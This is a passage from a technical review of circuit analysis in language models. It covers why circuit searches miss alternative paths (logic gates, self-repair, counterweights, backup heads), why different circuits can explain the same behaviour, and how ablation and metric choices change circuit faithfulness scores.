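The two tests can also disagree when removal does too much damage. Papers often measure how far the output moves from the original, so a larger change counts as better even if the removal has disrupted something unrelated. If the model strongly preferred the wrong name after the removal, the circuit would do very well on this measure, but its incompleteness score at $K = C$ would be poor because the model's logit difference would be far below zero.

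*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes two IOI circuits in GPT-2 that share only 4.1% of their edges. Removing either one leaves accuracy at about 46%, close to guessing between two names. Both circuits therefore pass the removal test, although each omits nearly all of the other's edges.

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned criteria of this kind into statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether removing it eliminates the behaviour, and whether it contains redundant edges. They applied the tests to six published circuits. The two synthetic circuits, built by hand into small transformers, had the ideal properties. The four discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees. Tests like these can show that a circuit falls short, but not which parts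 are missing or why the search overlooked them. Later work has concentrated on those two problems.

### Why search methods miss alternative paths

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains incomplete circuits with logic gates. Suppose a component B receives inputs from A1 and A2. In an AND gate, B needs both inputs to become active. In an OR gate, either is enough. In an ADDER gate, B adds up the separate contributions of the two inputs.

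The direction of patching decides which gates a search can find. A toy transformer from the paper makes it easy to compare corrupting one input in the original run with restoring one input in the corrupted run. It has two heads, each of which outputs 1 when active and 0 when ablated, except that A2 outputs 1.5 in the ADDER version. If $x$ is the sum of the two outputs, B computes $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ for AND, $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$ for OR and $\text{ReLU}(x)$ for ADDER. Changing A1 alone then has these effects on B:

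| Gate | Corrupting A1 in the original run | Restoring A1 in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| OR | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 → 1.5 | 0 → 1 |

Corrupting only one input misses the OR gate because the other input keeps B active. Restoring only one input misses the AND gate because B needs both inputs to activate.

Most search methods corrupt inputs, and they differ in what they recover from an OR gate. ACDC permanently ablates the first OR edge it tests, which makes the other edge necessary, so the search order determines which edge stays in the circuit. Edge Pruning learns which edges to keep by gradient descent. It also keeps only one OR edge, and the choice depends on the starting values. EAP misses both edges because it estimates each edge's effect while all the others are intact, when changing one input doesn't change the OR gate's output. All three methods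 recover AND and ADDER gates in full. If they restore inputs instead of corrupting them, they recover OR and ADDER gates in full but have the same trouble with AND gates.

Chen and colleagues did not test EAP-IG, which might miss fewer OR gates than EAP because it averages gradients. In the toy network, if both heads' outputs grow together from 0 to 1, B rises during the first half and then stays flat. The average gradient is about one half, so both edges would receive a clear score.

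The paper's remedy is to score every edge in both directions and combine the scores. Comparing the two searches also indicates the type of gate each edge belongs to. Edges found only by corrupting belong to AND gates, edges found only by restoring belong to OR gates, and edges found by both belong to ADDER gates. This comparison works only if the two searches return about the same number of edges. If one returns far fewer, it will miss some ADDER edges, which will then look like AND or OR edges.

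For the IOI task, the gates that Chen and colleagues recovered with ACDC fit the known classes of heads. AND gates usually combined different functions. For instance, one induction head needed input from both a duplicate token head and a previous token head. OR gates almost always connected heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The three name movers formed an ADDER gate at the output.

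The paper then compares circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges in GPT-2 small on three tasks. By the removal test, circuits found by the combined search were more complete than circuits of the same size found by corrupting alone. This held for all three search methods, and the gap was widest for EAP, which misses OR gates altogether. The paper plots the improvement as curves and doesn't give a single number for its size.

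The combined search also gave more consistent results across random seeds. For IOI circuits with 1,000 edges, it reduced the average difference between two runs by about 90 edges for Edge Pruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP. Faithfulness improved clearly only for EAP, and Chen and colleagues accept that their contribution is mainly theoretical.

These results do not establish completeness in the original sense, because removing just one edge from an AND gate is enough to break the gate in the removal test. The classification into gates is also an idealisation. Suppose B becomes active when at least two of its three inputs are present. Corrupting one input leaves B active, and restoring one input when all three are corrupted leaves B inactive. Testing single edges therefore misses all three inputs, whether the test corrupts or restores them.

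The gates also leave out backups that are inactive in the original run. Such a backup carries no signal until another component fails, so restoring its original output in a corrupted run adds nothing. The inputs to an OR gate, by contrast, both carry the signal all the time and are hidden only by their redundancy.

### Self-repair in trained models

The backup name movers in GPT-2 small come close to this description. After knocking out the three name movers, Wang and colleagues used an arbitrary cutoff to select eight of the heads that then influenced the output most. Four had resembled name movers before the knockout, while others attended equally to both names or mainly to the wrong one. After the knockout, the negative name movers reduced the right answer's score less, and one began to raise it.

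Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

Researchers measured the importance of each layer in two ways. The *direct effect* is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's top-ranked token, with everything else held fixed. The *total effect* is how much that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. Across 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect. This is unexpected, because ablation also deprives later layers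 of information, which should make the total effect at least as large.

The later layers were compensating. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the preferred token, also lowered it less when an earlier layer was no longer raising it. Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit when the ablated layer was in the middle of the network. A small change in output after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant, yet ACDC discards edges on this evidence.

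Ablating a whole layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text, in models of several families and sizes. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

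If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was partial and erratic. For the same head, it could be almost absent on one token and larger than the head's original contribution on another. In the second case, ablating the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single mechanism.

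They attribute perhaps 30% of it to LayerNorm, the rescaling step that circuit analyses usually ignore. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to its length. Ablating a useful head tends to shorten the stream, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. If no other component responds, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

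Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the ablated head contributed 0.5 of that, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.02 \times 10 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.31$, so a 2% change in scale hides 38% of the head's contribution. No other head or MLP takes over in such a case, so researchers have no missing backup to add to the circuit.

### Opposition that was there all along

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has one main explanation. They say the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the ablated component in the intact model, and that ablation only releases this opposition.

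Suppose that one component adds 2 to the right answer's logit and a later one subtracts 0.8 in response, so that together they add 1.2. Ablating the first component removes both contributions, and the logit falls by 1.2 instead of 2. No component has taken over the first one's function, but the smaller drop makes it look as if 0.8 of the damage has been repaired.

To distinguish this from a backup that switches on after a failure, they varied the signal gradually. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as these judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to different strengths $\lambda$, where 1 is the original value, 0 is halfway between the values for the true and the false version of a statement, and −1 is the value for the opposite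 version. They then measured the contribution $E$ of other directions in the model, such as the output of a single later neuron. A backup that switches on would contribute nothing new until the signal had fallen to some level. Instead, the contributions followed roughly straight lines,

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the altered neurons. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two others well, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Of 81 directions, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero. For 52 of these it was negative, so they helped more as the main signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call them *counterweights*.

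Seven of the ten testable heads in the IOI circuit followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights, meaning they had negative slopes. A head with a negative slope can still contribute positively if its "own" part is large enough, so this is consistent with the finding that some backup name movers already help a little in the intact model.

The study covers one main task with a single-word answer, and it selected directions whose output is related to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may be different elsewhere. LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked, which conflicts with Rushing and Nanda's result. The two results are hard to compare because deleting a head usually shortens the residual stream, while giving a neuron the value it has for the opposite statement doesn't necessarily shorten it.

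*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment on Pythia-410M that removed, one by one, ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text. As more were removed, the backup response gradually grew, and other heads that normally suppress copying opposed the answer less, until they had almost stopped by the tenth removal. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads did not produce the same backup response. The backups must therefore also react to changes that reach them by other routes, which a circuit that records only direct connections would omit.

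Components often oppose each other even without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the network tended to undo part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed too. Ablating a layer in such a model also removes the next layer's correction, so the measured effect is smaller than the ablated layer's own contribution would suggest.

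However, this cannot account for the IOI backups, because GPT-2 was one of the two model families without the pattern. The pattern Patrawala and colleagues found is also more widespread than self-repair, occurring several times on nearly every token.

If much of the apparent repair comes from components that stop opposing the behaviour, a complete circuit has to include those components. A researcher who keeps only the helpful heads may get a more faithful circuit, as with the 13-head version of the IOI circuit, but will wrongly predict the effects of intervening on the model.

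### Searching again with the main path removed

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, search for backups directly. The researcher names a set $S$ of primary components. The method then measures the effect of ablating each other component twice, once with $S$ in place and once with $S$ removed, and ranks the components by how much the effect grows:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ present}),$$

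where $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output when component $u$ is ablated.

They also proved that measurements on the intact model can fail to distinguish a backup component from an idle one. Suppose a primary component writes 1 to the output, a backup writes 1 minus whatever the primary writes, and an idle component always writes 0. In the intact model, the backup and the idle component both write 0, and ablating either has no effect. Once the primary is removed, the backup writes 1, so ablating it removes the answer, while ablating the idle component still has no effect.

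The proof shows that a backup can be perfectly dormant, but the eight documented backup name movers in GPT-2 small were not completely dormant. Together they contributed 0.57 to the logit difference before Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers, and 1.68 afterwards. Even so, methods that use only the intact model had difficulty finding them. The best of these methods ranked a documented backup above another head about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Conditional co-ablation did so 94% of the time. This figure fell to 40% when the researchers instead removed other trios of heads whose removal did similar damage, so the method's success depended on removing the name movers specifically.

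To check that the top-ranked heads do the repairing, the researchers removed the name movers and held the eight top-ranked heads at their original outputs so that they could not respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when eight random heads were held fixed instead. In a separate check, the researchers fixed LayerNorm's scaling factor at its original value. The documented backups kept about 80% of their growth, so rescaling cannot be the main reason they become important.

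Gong and colleagues then returned to the completeness criterion, with the three name movers as $K$. They compared how much removing these heads hurts the circuit with how much it hurts the model. The gap was 0.47 for a circuit without backups and 0.30 for the documented circuit. Adding the eight top-ranked heads to the circuit without backups reduced its gap to 0.24. One of the comparison methods reduced the gap to 0.18, but it picked heads with large effects in general, and removing those heads disturbed the model's output on unrelated text far more. A small gap on one subset therefore does not prove that the added heads are the right backups.

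The evidence is weaker beyond the name movers. The ranking agreed with a separate measurement of repair in eleven of twelve experiments on several mechanisms in GPT-2 small, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In each of eight other models, the selected heads completed a circuit better than random heads did, but they beat a stronger alternative, the next most important induction heads, in five.

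The method also requires the researcher to know the primary components in advance, and it tests only the effect of removing them. The IOI circuit failed worst on subsets that combined heads from several classes and would have been hard to guess beforehand.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that any efficient method can find every missing part. It proves that many versions of the search for circuits in multilayer perceptrons are intractable, including some that require only an approximate answer. Restricting the size of the network or the circuit often doesn't help. These are worst-case results, so trained networks may be easier to analyse. Some searches with weaker requirements are tractable, such as the search for a circuit that does the task and contains at least one part it needs. But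 a circuit that meets this standard can still be incomplete, as {A} is in the two-path example.

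## Whether one behaviour has more than one valid circuit

Nobody can check every possible circuit in a language model, but it is feasible in a very small network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained small multilayer perceptrons to compute logic functions, then counted all the explanations that met the field's criteria.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

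They distinguish two strategies. *Where-then-what* starts with a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then works out what its parts compute, as Wang and colleagues did for IOI. *What-then-where* starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for the neurons that hold its intermediate values. Researchers usually test this alignment between algorithm and neurons with an *interchange intervention*, in which they replace the chosen neurons' activations with those from another input and make the same swap in the algorithm. The alignment is perfect if the model and the algorithm then give the same output every time.

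Their main example has two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Méloux and colleagues found:

- 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly when run on their own;
- an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total;
- 159 perfect alignments for just two candidate algorithms.

One of the algorithms computes "A or B" and "not both", then checks that both results are true. The other computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then checks whether either result is true. Both algorithms had perfect alignments in the same network.

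A single neuron can have several interpretations because its activation can take many values, while a logic gate outputs only 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.2 for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. If activations above 0.1 count as 1, the neuron is an OR gate. With a cutoff of 0.4 it copies the first input, and with a cutoff of 1.0 it is an AND gate. Later neurons use the activation in ways that rule out some of these interpretations, but often not all of them.

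The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, and the median number of alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but the effect levelled off after about four gates.

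These counts overstate the choice a careful researcher would face. They are not limited to minimal circuits, so some of the 85 may differ only in unnecessary neurons. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, which puts few constraints on an explanation. But preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

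Méloux and colleagues accept that such explanations may still be useful. Researchers could drop the requirement of uniqueness and ask only that an explanation help them predict and control the network. If they do want a unique explanation, they need stricter criteria, such as requiring it to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify whatever it leaves out. Even stricter criteria might not produce a unique explanation. In physics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics assume different basic quantities but predict the same results.

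### Interventions that separate the candidates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) examines uniqueness in the two-path model, in which A and B both copy the input to an OR gate, so the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are all perfectly faithful. Minimality rules out {A, B} but does not decide between {A} and {B}. No other preference that treats A and B alike can decide between them, because swapping A and B leaves the model unchanged.

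The minimality requirement also rules out {A, B}, the only circuit that describes the whole model. To recover it, the paper adds interventions on single components. If we set A to 1 while the input is 0, the model outputs 1, but the circuit {B} predicts 0 because it does not contain A. The circuit {A} fails in the same way when we set B to 1. Only {A, B} predicts the model's output correctly in every case.

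As long as some candidate circuit predicts every intervention result exactly, further interventions can only shrink the set of candidates that do. Researchers still need a minimality criterion, because interventions do not exclude circuits with idle components. They should first use interventions to exclude circuits that are too small, then choose the smallest that remains.

In this example we know which interventions to try. In a large network, backup paths may work only in certain contexts, and finding them is an open problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit the evidence, instead of whichever one the search returned.

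### Two circuits that share 4% of their edges

Chen and colleagues, in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. Their search gives every edge $e$ a trainable number $l_e$, and the function $\sigma$ turns this into a value between 0 and 1 that indicates how strongly the search favours keeping the edge. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers so that the circuit does the task with few edges and the rest of the model fails at it. After finding one circuit $R$, they search again with an extra penalty

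$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e),$$

where $|E|$ is the number of edges in the model. The penalty grows with every edge of $R$ that the new circuit keeps.

The two IOI circuits found this way have 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each gets 100% of the prompts right. They share 96 edges, a Jaccard overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Without the penalty, two runs from different seeds overlapped by 18.5%. On eight other tasks, the penalised search found pairs that overlapped by between 5% and 11%. The IOI circuits overlapped much more in their components, by 64%, so they differ mainly in how the components are connected.

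Chen and colleagues conclude that one task can have many competing mechanisms, all active in normal operation. They contrast these mechanisms with backup heads, which become important only after damage.

In the removal test, removing either circuit left the model close to guessing, which is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. If the two circuits were independent routes to the answer, like A and B in the two-path model, one would still work after the other was removed. Either both circuits depend on the 96 edges they share, or removing more than a thousand edges damages the model so badly that the remaining circuit cannot work.

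A larger experiment suggests that shared edges matter a great deal. Chen and colleagues ran the penalised search 20 times. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all of them, yet those 11 alone reached more than 90% accuracy. A typical circuit had about 930 edges, so most of them add little to its accuracy, but Jaccard overlap weights every edge equally.

Among the 11 edges, Chen and colleagues found three that reach 86.7% accuracy by themselves. These edges run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. When the researchers deleted them from the circuits they had found, average accuracy fell to 52%.

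They say that even this chain is not essential. Deleting any one of its edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while deleting any two lowered it to about 31%. This is puzzling, because deleting one edge should already break the chain. When they searched separately for each order of the two names, they also found sparse circuits that did the task without any of the three edges. When they searched for a single circuit to handle both orders, every circuit they found without the three edges stayed below 80% accuracy.

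### What a circuit does when everything else is zero

Chen and colleagues set every edge outside the circuit to zero. They did this instead of patching in signals from another prompt because those signals still carry a lot of information, so a circuit that works with them may not work alone. But zeroing nearly every edge puts the model in a state it never enters on ordinary text.

The three-edge circuit contains no edge into the head's query or key inputs. With everything else set to zero, these inputs are the same at every position, so the head has to attend equally to all the tokens so far. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of the names it attends to. The wrong name appears twice in the prompt and the right name once, so equal attention should lower the wrong name's logit more, which probably explains why the circuit prefers the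 right name. If so, the circuit gets its answer from a head that lowers the right name's logit in the intact model.

Zero ablation also makes circuits less consistent across runs. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC several times on IOI, changing only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer. When they patched in signals from corrupted prompts, 29% of the edges found in any run appeared in every run (174 of 608). When they used zeros instead, 4% did (302 of 6,951).

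A search that optimises a mask can tune tens of thousands of numbers to make the circuit choose correctly between two names, so it may combine edges into a route that the intact model never uses. This is less of a risk when the circuit has to match the model more closely. With Edge Pruning, another mask-based method, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 6% when the search rewarded only the right answer, and by 34% when circuits had to match the model's whole output distribution.

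Running the same search on a network with random weights would be a useful control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends such comparisons for all interpretability methods. If the search also found accurate circuits in the random network, the accuracy of the GPT-2 circuits would be weak evidence about how GPT-2 works.

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that circuits with low overlap should exist:

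1. Ignore the model's normalisation steps and assume that, near its normal operation, each edge makes a fixed contribution to the logits. A circuit's effect is then the sum of its edges' contributions.
2. There are $\binom{|E|}{s}$ circuits with $s$ edges. Divide the space of possible effects into small boxes. If there are enough circuits per box, some box must contain two circuits that share few edges.
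3. Two circuits in the same box produce nearly the same logits. If the model prefers its answer by a wide enough margin, such small differences do not change the answer.

The counting step shows only that the two circuits agree with each other. Their agreement with the full model is an assumption, though it is a large part of what needed to be proved.

The condition in step 2 is also very hard to meet, because the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of outputs the circuits have to match. For circuits with 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges and an overlap of at most 4.1%, a rough calculation shows that the condition holds for only about four outputs, such as the logit differences on four prompts. This assumes that the largest effect of a single edge equals the width of a box. Circuits with low overlap may exist even when the condition fails, but the theorem does not explain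 why two of them would agree on an entire test set.

### Different edges, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from circuits that also differ in their edges. They studied a copying task in which a model reads a random sequence such as "A B C D", then unrelated words, then "A B C", and has to continue with "D". They grouped words into four bands by their frequency in the model's training text and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They used ACDC to extract three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, 75 circuits in all.

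In the largest model, the average overlap between circuits was only 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, so repeating the extraction on new samples from the same band changed the circuit almost as much as changing the band did. The circuits had at first seemed specialised because those for rare words were larger in the four bigger models, and circuits from the same band shared slightly more edges than circuits from different bands.

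When the researchers tested each circuit on the other bands, they found little sign of specialisation. Average accuracy was only two to three percentage points higher on a circuit's own band. Transfer was sometimes asymmetrical. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words reached 92% on more common words, while circuits found with common words reached 72% on rarer ones, probably because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the common-word circuits' edges. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, the asymmetry usually went the other way.

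The circuits also shared a common core. Edges found in all five conditions recovered 14% to 71% of the full circuit's accuracy, with the lowest figure in the largest model. Edges found in at least three conditions closed 99% or more of the remaining gap in the four larger models. The core was rich in heads known to do this kind of copying. Some of these heads record which token came before, and others use that record to find the earlier match and copy what followed.

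The variation probably arises because ACDC keeps only one of two interchangeable edges, and small differences in the data can determine which. Bayat Makou and colleagues use the term "phantom specialization" for circuits that look adapted to different inputs but do the same computation.

A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests could have detected a real difference. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task with two cues, one for copying the answer from the prompt and the other for recalling it from a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different groups of components for copying and recall. The same circuit tests then detected differences in both the edges and the function.

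They also replaced the residual stream at the last position with that from a prompt in another frequency band. In the four larger models, the output then followed the other prompt at least 94% of the time. But if the swap happens late in the network, the last position may already hold the answer, in which case the swap would succeed even if the model computed its answers differently in the two bands.

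The transfer result is less clear with other ablations. When Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced signals with averages, the edges outside the core helped up to seven points more on their own band than on others, but the difference was not statistically significant. When they replaced signals with zeros, the circuits of the three largest models barely worked. They also treated each edge as the same at every token position and did not examine features inside components, so specialisation could still exist at those levels.

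Researchers can miss all this if they test circuits too leniently. When testing a circuit, many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, including edges the search rejected. In the largest Pythia model, this raised the accuracy of the core found in all five conditions from about 12% to about 97%. In the smallest, accuracy rose by 22 percentage points. A circuit that fails on its own can therefore look nearly complete, and two circuits with different edges can look identical.

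### Every subset of twelve neurons

Uniqueness is easier to check for small groups of neurons. The interpretability company Goodfire described a group of 18 neurons in Qwen3-32B whose removal changed the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how much of such a group is necessary, using groups of 12 neurons in smaller models so that all 4,096 subsets of each group could be tested.

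In one experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons' effects added up almost perfectly, and the same group worked on reworded and new questions. By the usual standards, this would be strong evidence that the group helps the model recall capitals.

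But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from *other* capital questions, the answers barely changed. The activations were nearly the same on every question, so they could hardly carry information about Paris or Stockholm. The model needed a roughly constant signal from these neurons, and zero ablation removed it. The comparison with random neurons could not reveal this because it shows only that the group matters, not what information it carries.

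The main experiment tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on two-step questions. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", the model has to identify Simba and then Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question about the main character into the two-step question. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 10 of 11 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama 3.2 1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma 3 1B. Copying the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

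The full group was rarely necessary, and the smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 questions where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. Such pairs existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the model's original preference was weak (a logit difference below 4), but only 4 of the 13 where it was strong. Yavuz chose this cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern is tentative.

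Simple arithmetic makes it plausible, however. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the logit difference by 1. If the difference starts at 2.5, any three neurons reverse the answer, and the 12 can be divided into four non-overlapping groups of three. If it starts at 6.5, reversing the answer takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven must overlap. The neurons work the same way in both cases, but a group that reverses the answer looks indispensable only in the second case.

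These subsets are also not circuits in the usual sense, because neurons that can change an answer may not be able to produce it. Yavuz tested only the last token position and 12 preselected neurons. Part of the effect was plain disruption, since copying activations from unrelated two-step questions also weakened the right answer considerably. But the same 12 neurons had much less effect when Yavuz applied them to other questions with matching first-step activations, so this group was specific to its question, unlike the capital-city group.

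### Looking for what different circuits have in common

If many sets of edges can do the same computation, the edges may be the wrong place to look for a unique explanation. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looks instead for a small subspace of a model's activations that is necessary and sufficient for a task and recurs across separately trained models.

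The method collects activations at one layer in a matrix $H$, with one row per input, and the gradients of the task's outputs with respect to those activations in a matrix $J$. It then computes the singular value decomposition

$$H J^\top = U \Sigma V^\top.$$

The largest singular values in $\Sigma$ correspond to directions along which the activations vary a lot and strongly affect the output. The *algorithmic core* is the subspace spanned by the first few of these directions. To test it, Schiffman keeps only the part of each activation inside the core and checks that the model still performs well, then removes that part and checks that performance falls to near chance.

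Three small transformers were trained from different seeds to predict a random process with four states. Each had a three-dimensional core within its 64-dimensional activation. The cores pointed in almost perpendicular directions, but a linear transformation could match their contents with an average correlation of about 0.99. Within each core, the steps from one token to the next also had nearly the same characteristic rates of change as the true process. The cores therefore held the same information, even though a comparison of weights or directions would have shown three different models.

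Some of this agreement is unavoidable because the correct predictions for four states generally vary in three dimensions, which any accurate network must represent somewhere. The core may therefore reflect what the task requires more than how a particular model does it. Schiffman partly accepts this, and describes the aim as finding what transformers must do rather than what they happen to do.

When a task allows several methods, the cores can differ too. Transformers that learned to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 53 all did so by representing the numbers as rotations around circles, but the set of rotation speeds varied from run to run. Only one speed is strictly necessary. When training continued with a penalty on large weights, the models spread the computation over more and more speeds, and their cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50.

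Schiffman found that a single direction controlled the preference for singular or plural verbs in each of six language models, from GPT-2 small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Removing the direction impaired subject-verb agreement, and reversing it made the models choose the wrong verb form. This is useful for controlling a model, but it is little evidence of whether the six models work out the subject's number in the same way. The test measures only the preference for plural over singular verbs, and two quite different circuits could both end by writing that preference into the residual stream.

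A stronger test would compare the steps of a computation as well as its results. Schiffman partly does this for IOI, where the same six models have cores at two places in the network. A linear map describes how the first core determines the second, and it carries over from one model family to another. Finding the same map in different models is better evidence that they share a method than finding the same single direction, though different sets of heads could still implement that map.

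## How the analyst's choices change a circuit and its score

Two researchers can obtain different circuits for the same behaviour in the same model simply because they set up the analysis differently. Every circuit study involves at least five choices:

1. The ablation signal can be zeros, an average, or the signal from another prompt, which many papers call resampling.
2. The corrupted prompt determines which information the ablation destroys. In IOI, a twin that changes only the repeated name still contains both candidate answers. An edge that carries only the name "Mary" then transmits the same signal in both runs, so the circuit can do without it. If the twin contains three new names, the circuit needs that edge.
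3. The metric compares the circuit's output with the model's. It may be the logit difference, accuracy, or the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two output distributions are.
4. The discovery method, such as ACDC or EAP-IG, ranks or prunes the edges.
5. The size threshold sets how many edges stay. The top 100 and the top 1,000 edges of a single ranking have a Jaccard overlap of only 10%, although one circuit contains the other.

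Changing the discovery method alone can substantially change the circuit. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies language models that grade text, compares the 200 highest-ranked edges from two related methods. Their overlap averaged only 42%, though this was far above chance.

### Retesting the IOI circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, gave an early demonstration of how much such choices matter. They compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then retested the IOI circuit, which had kept 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference in the original study. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads, used averages as the replacement signal, and distinguished between token positions. Changing these details moved the score:

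- Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised it substantially. With token positions kept separate, the median was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did.
- Signals from single corrupted prompts gave lower scores than averages, though the difference was statistically clear only for whole heads.
- Ablating at every token position lowered the score.
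- Averaging over a larger set of corrupted prompts raised it.

The result for edges is the most awkward one, because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges.

Even the order of averaging and dividing affects a circuit's score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 6 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 4 and 1. If we average first and then divide, the circuit recovers 5/6.5, or 77%, of the model's logit difference. If we compute a percentage for each prompt first, we get 67% and 200%, which average 133%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues reversed the order, the IOI circuit's score rose substantially, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model fairly well on average but poorly on many individual prompts.

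The choice of ablation signal can also change which circuit is correct. One example is a tiny transformer that outputs, for each position in a text, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Researchers compiled it from a program, so they know what every edge does. The position of each token is the only information that one attention head uses from one of its input edges. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's signal with the signal from another prompt doesn't change the output, and the correct circuit leaves the edge out. Replacing the signal with zeros removes the positions the head needs, so the correct circuit then includes the edge.

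Conmy and colleagues had included this edge in the reference circuit, but they tested search methods that used signals from other prompts, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues matched the reference circuit to the ablation, all three methods they tested recovered it perfectly.

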